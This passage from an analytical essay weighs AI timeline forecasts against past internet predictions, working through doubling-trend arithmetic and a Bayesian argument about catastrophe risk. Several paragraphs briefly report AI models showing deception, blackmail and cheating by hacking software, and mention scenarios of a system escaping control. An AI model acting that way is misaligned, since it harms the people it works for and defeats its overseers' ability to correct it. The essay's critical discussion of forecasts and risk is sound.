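In April 2026, however, both men moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing one's mind in public is a good habit, and Tetlock's better forecasters had it. But Lifland's median moved 29 years in four years, which suggests that the evidence doesn't determine the date very precisely.

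Their newest method is easy to check. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and suppose u − 1 keeps doubling every five months. Kokotajlo thinks automated coding corresponds to a factor of about 20, so the wait is

months = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months | May 2028 |
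| 4 times | 13 months | September 2027 |

The lowest figure is near the top of the range in a study by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, and METR thinks its estimate was too low. The highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. These two figures give answers 20 months apart, even if the trend holds. Negroponte's forecast of a billion users failed because the trend slowed, and nobody knows whether the AI trend will slow too.

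Kokotajlo and Lifland now make their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the technical question clearer, but it also gives them an excuse if governments or companies slow down, rather like the ten spoilers in "The Long Boom".

### People who draw the parallel themselves

In his 2023 column, Krugman drew a cautious lesson from the internet. He thought AI's economic effects might be large but would probably take longer to arrive than many people expect. Most of what people consume is still physical goods or in-person services, which moving information around has changed rather little. This argument works well for chatbots but is weaker for a system that could design better robots or drugs. Krugman allowed for that by saying that AI might "really, truly, be a big thing".

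Peter Leyden, who co-wrote "The Long Boom", sees grounds for hope in the same history. His project "The Many, Many Positive Possibilities of Generative AI" brings together people in Silicon Valley to describe how the technology could produce a new age of abundance. Karpf thinks Leyden is repeating himself, because Leyden concedes a few errors in the first forecast but still insists that it broadly came true. Karpf is not worried about an AI apocalypse either, but he expects a few big companies to take the money out of journalism and wants new institutions and rules to deal with them.

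In TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025), the historian Kate Flach compares how companies sold the internet with how they now sell AI. Companies in the 1990s promised households leisure and togetherness. "Web TV", a television with internet access, was supposed to bring the family back to the living room, but it didn't. She argues that AI companies mainly tell businesses they will be "left behind" without AI. She concludes that nobody should take the producers' predictions at face value, including Bill Gates's forecast that AI will replace many teachers and doctors within a decade.

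Flach is right that sellers' promises need checking, and Amodei has an obvious stake in AI. But a commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Gates also had a commercial interest in 1995, when he described something very like the smartphone.

### Where the parallel breaks

The internet carried messages between people, so its effects depended on how people used it, but AI systems can take actions themselves. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software among the behaviours AI models have already shown. Harm might therefore not require millions of willing users, or years for organisations to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people still decide how much access to give these systems, which makes control partly a question about use, as long as the systems stay within that access.

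AI can also speed up its own development, because AI companies use it to write programs and run research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists this as one reason AI progress gets faster as AI becomes more useful. Engineers in the 1990s used computers to design better chips, but the effect was much weaker. A forecaster who ignores this feedback loop could make the same kind of mistake as Metcalfe, who overlooked how rising demand would pay for more capacity.

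How strong the loop will be is uncertain. Even in *AI 2027*, research on better methods speeds up tenfold by June 2027, but overall progress speeds up only about fivefold. Half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

If computing power or experiments turn out to be a tighter limit than that, progress will be slower.

The internet is also only one precedent. Electricity took longer to spread and probably mattered more, while nuclear weapons changed relations between governments within a few years without ordinary people adopting anything. Wise also found that people predict technologies better than their effects, in forecasts from 1890 to 1940, so that finding has somewhat wider support. But none of these technologies could do research or make plans. If AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, they will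 all be poor guides.

### What surviving shows about rare catastrophes

People often answer warnings about AI by pointing out that earlier predictions of disaster, such as Kirkpatrick Sale's, were wrong. How much this proves depends on how likely the forecasters said disaster was.

Take two views of some danger. One gives it a 10% chance of destroying civilisation over a certain period, and the other gives it no chance. Start by treating the two views as equally likely to be correct. If civilisation survives, the first view had predicted this with 90% probability and the second with 100%, so the chance that the first is correct becomes

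(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Surviving has barely changed anything. The result is very different for a confident prophet:

| Risk over the period, on the first view | Chance that view is correct, before | After surviving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

If Sale had been 90% sure that society would collapse by 2020, its survival would have been strong evidence against his view. It would have been only weak evidence against a forecast of 10% risk. Someone who initially thought a 10% risk in every 25-year period, the length of Sale's bet, was as likely as no risk would need to see 28 periods of survival, or 700 years, before giving the 10% view less than a 5% chance.

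Humanity's survival to December 2026 is even less informative about Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, which is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone and people who expect it to be harmless both predicted that humanity would still be alive. Survival therefore leaves the even odds unchanged at 50%.

The even odds were only a starting point, so this doesn't show that the risk is 10% or any other number. Evidence about the risk has to come from elsewhere, such as how AI systems behave as they become more capable. The behaviours Amodei lists support the premise that training does not reliably produce the goals people want, but they are much weaker evidence for the later steps, in which a system escapes control and kills everyone.

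### Questions to ask of an AI forecast

- Which part is about the technology, and which about society? Negroponte was right that video shops would close and wrong about the nation state. A forecast that AI will design new drugs and end poverty needs two separate judgements.
- If the forecast relies on a defect, would anyone pay to fix it, and could they? Stoll's complaints about search and payment expired because the answer was yes. Employers will pay for AI that makes fewer mistakes, but nobody knows how hard some of the mistakes will be to remove.
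- What would count as a miss, and by when? Metcalfe defined "collapse" only after he had predicted it, and Kelly's "not even close" caused trouble 25 years later. "Disrupt half of entry-level jobs" has the same weakness.
- How much does the forecast add to a simple trend? Cerf beat both "no change" and continued doubling. An AI forecaster who expects a trend to bend should say when and why.
- How many things have to happen together? Sale needed three disasters at once. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, some single steps are far more likely than the whole story.
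- Who could respond, and would they? Network engineers bought more capacity, and governments protected the ozone layer. For AI, the answer depends on whether a danger shows itself while there is still time to act.
- What does the forecaster do after a miss? Leyden decided that "The Long Boom" had mostly come true. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their misses and changed their dates, which makes their next forecast easier to learn from even if it is also wrong.
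- What would it cost to act on the forecast if it's wrong, and to ignore it if it's right? Metcalfe's request for more cooperation was cheap, and so are some proposals about AI, such as testing models before release. Halting development would cost far more, so it needs either a higher probability or a larger loss to justify it.
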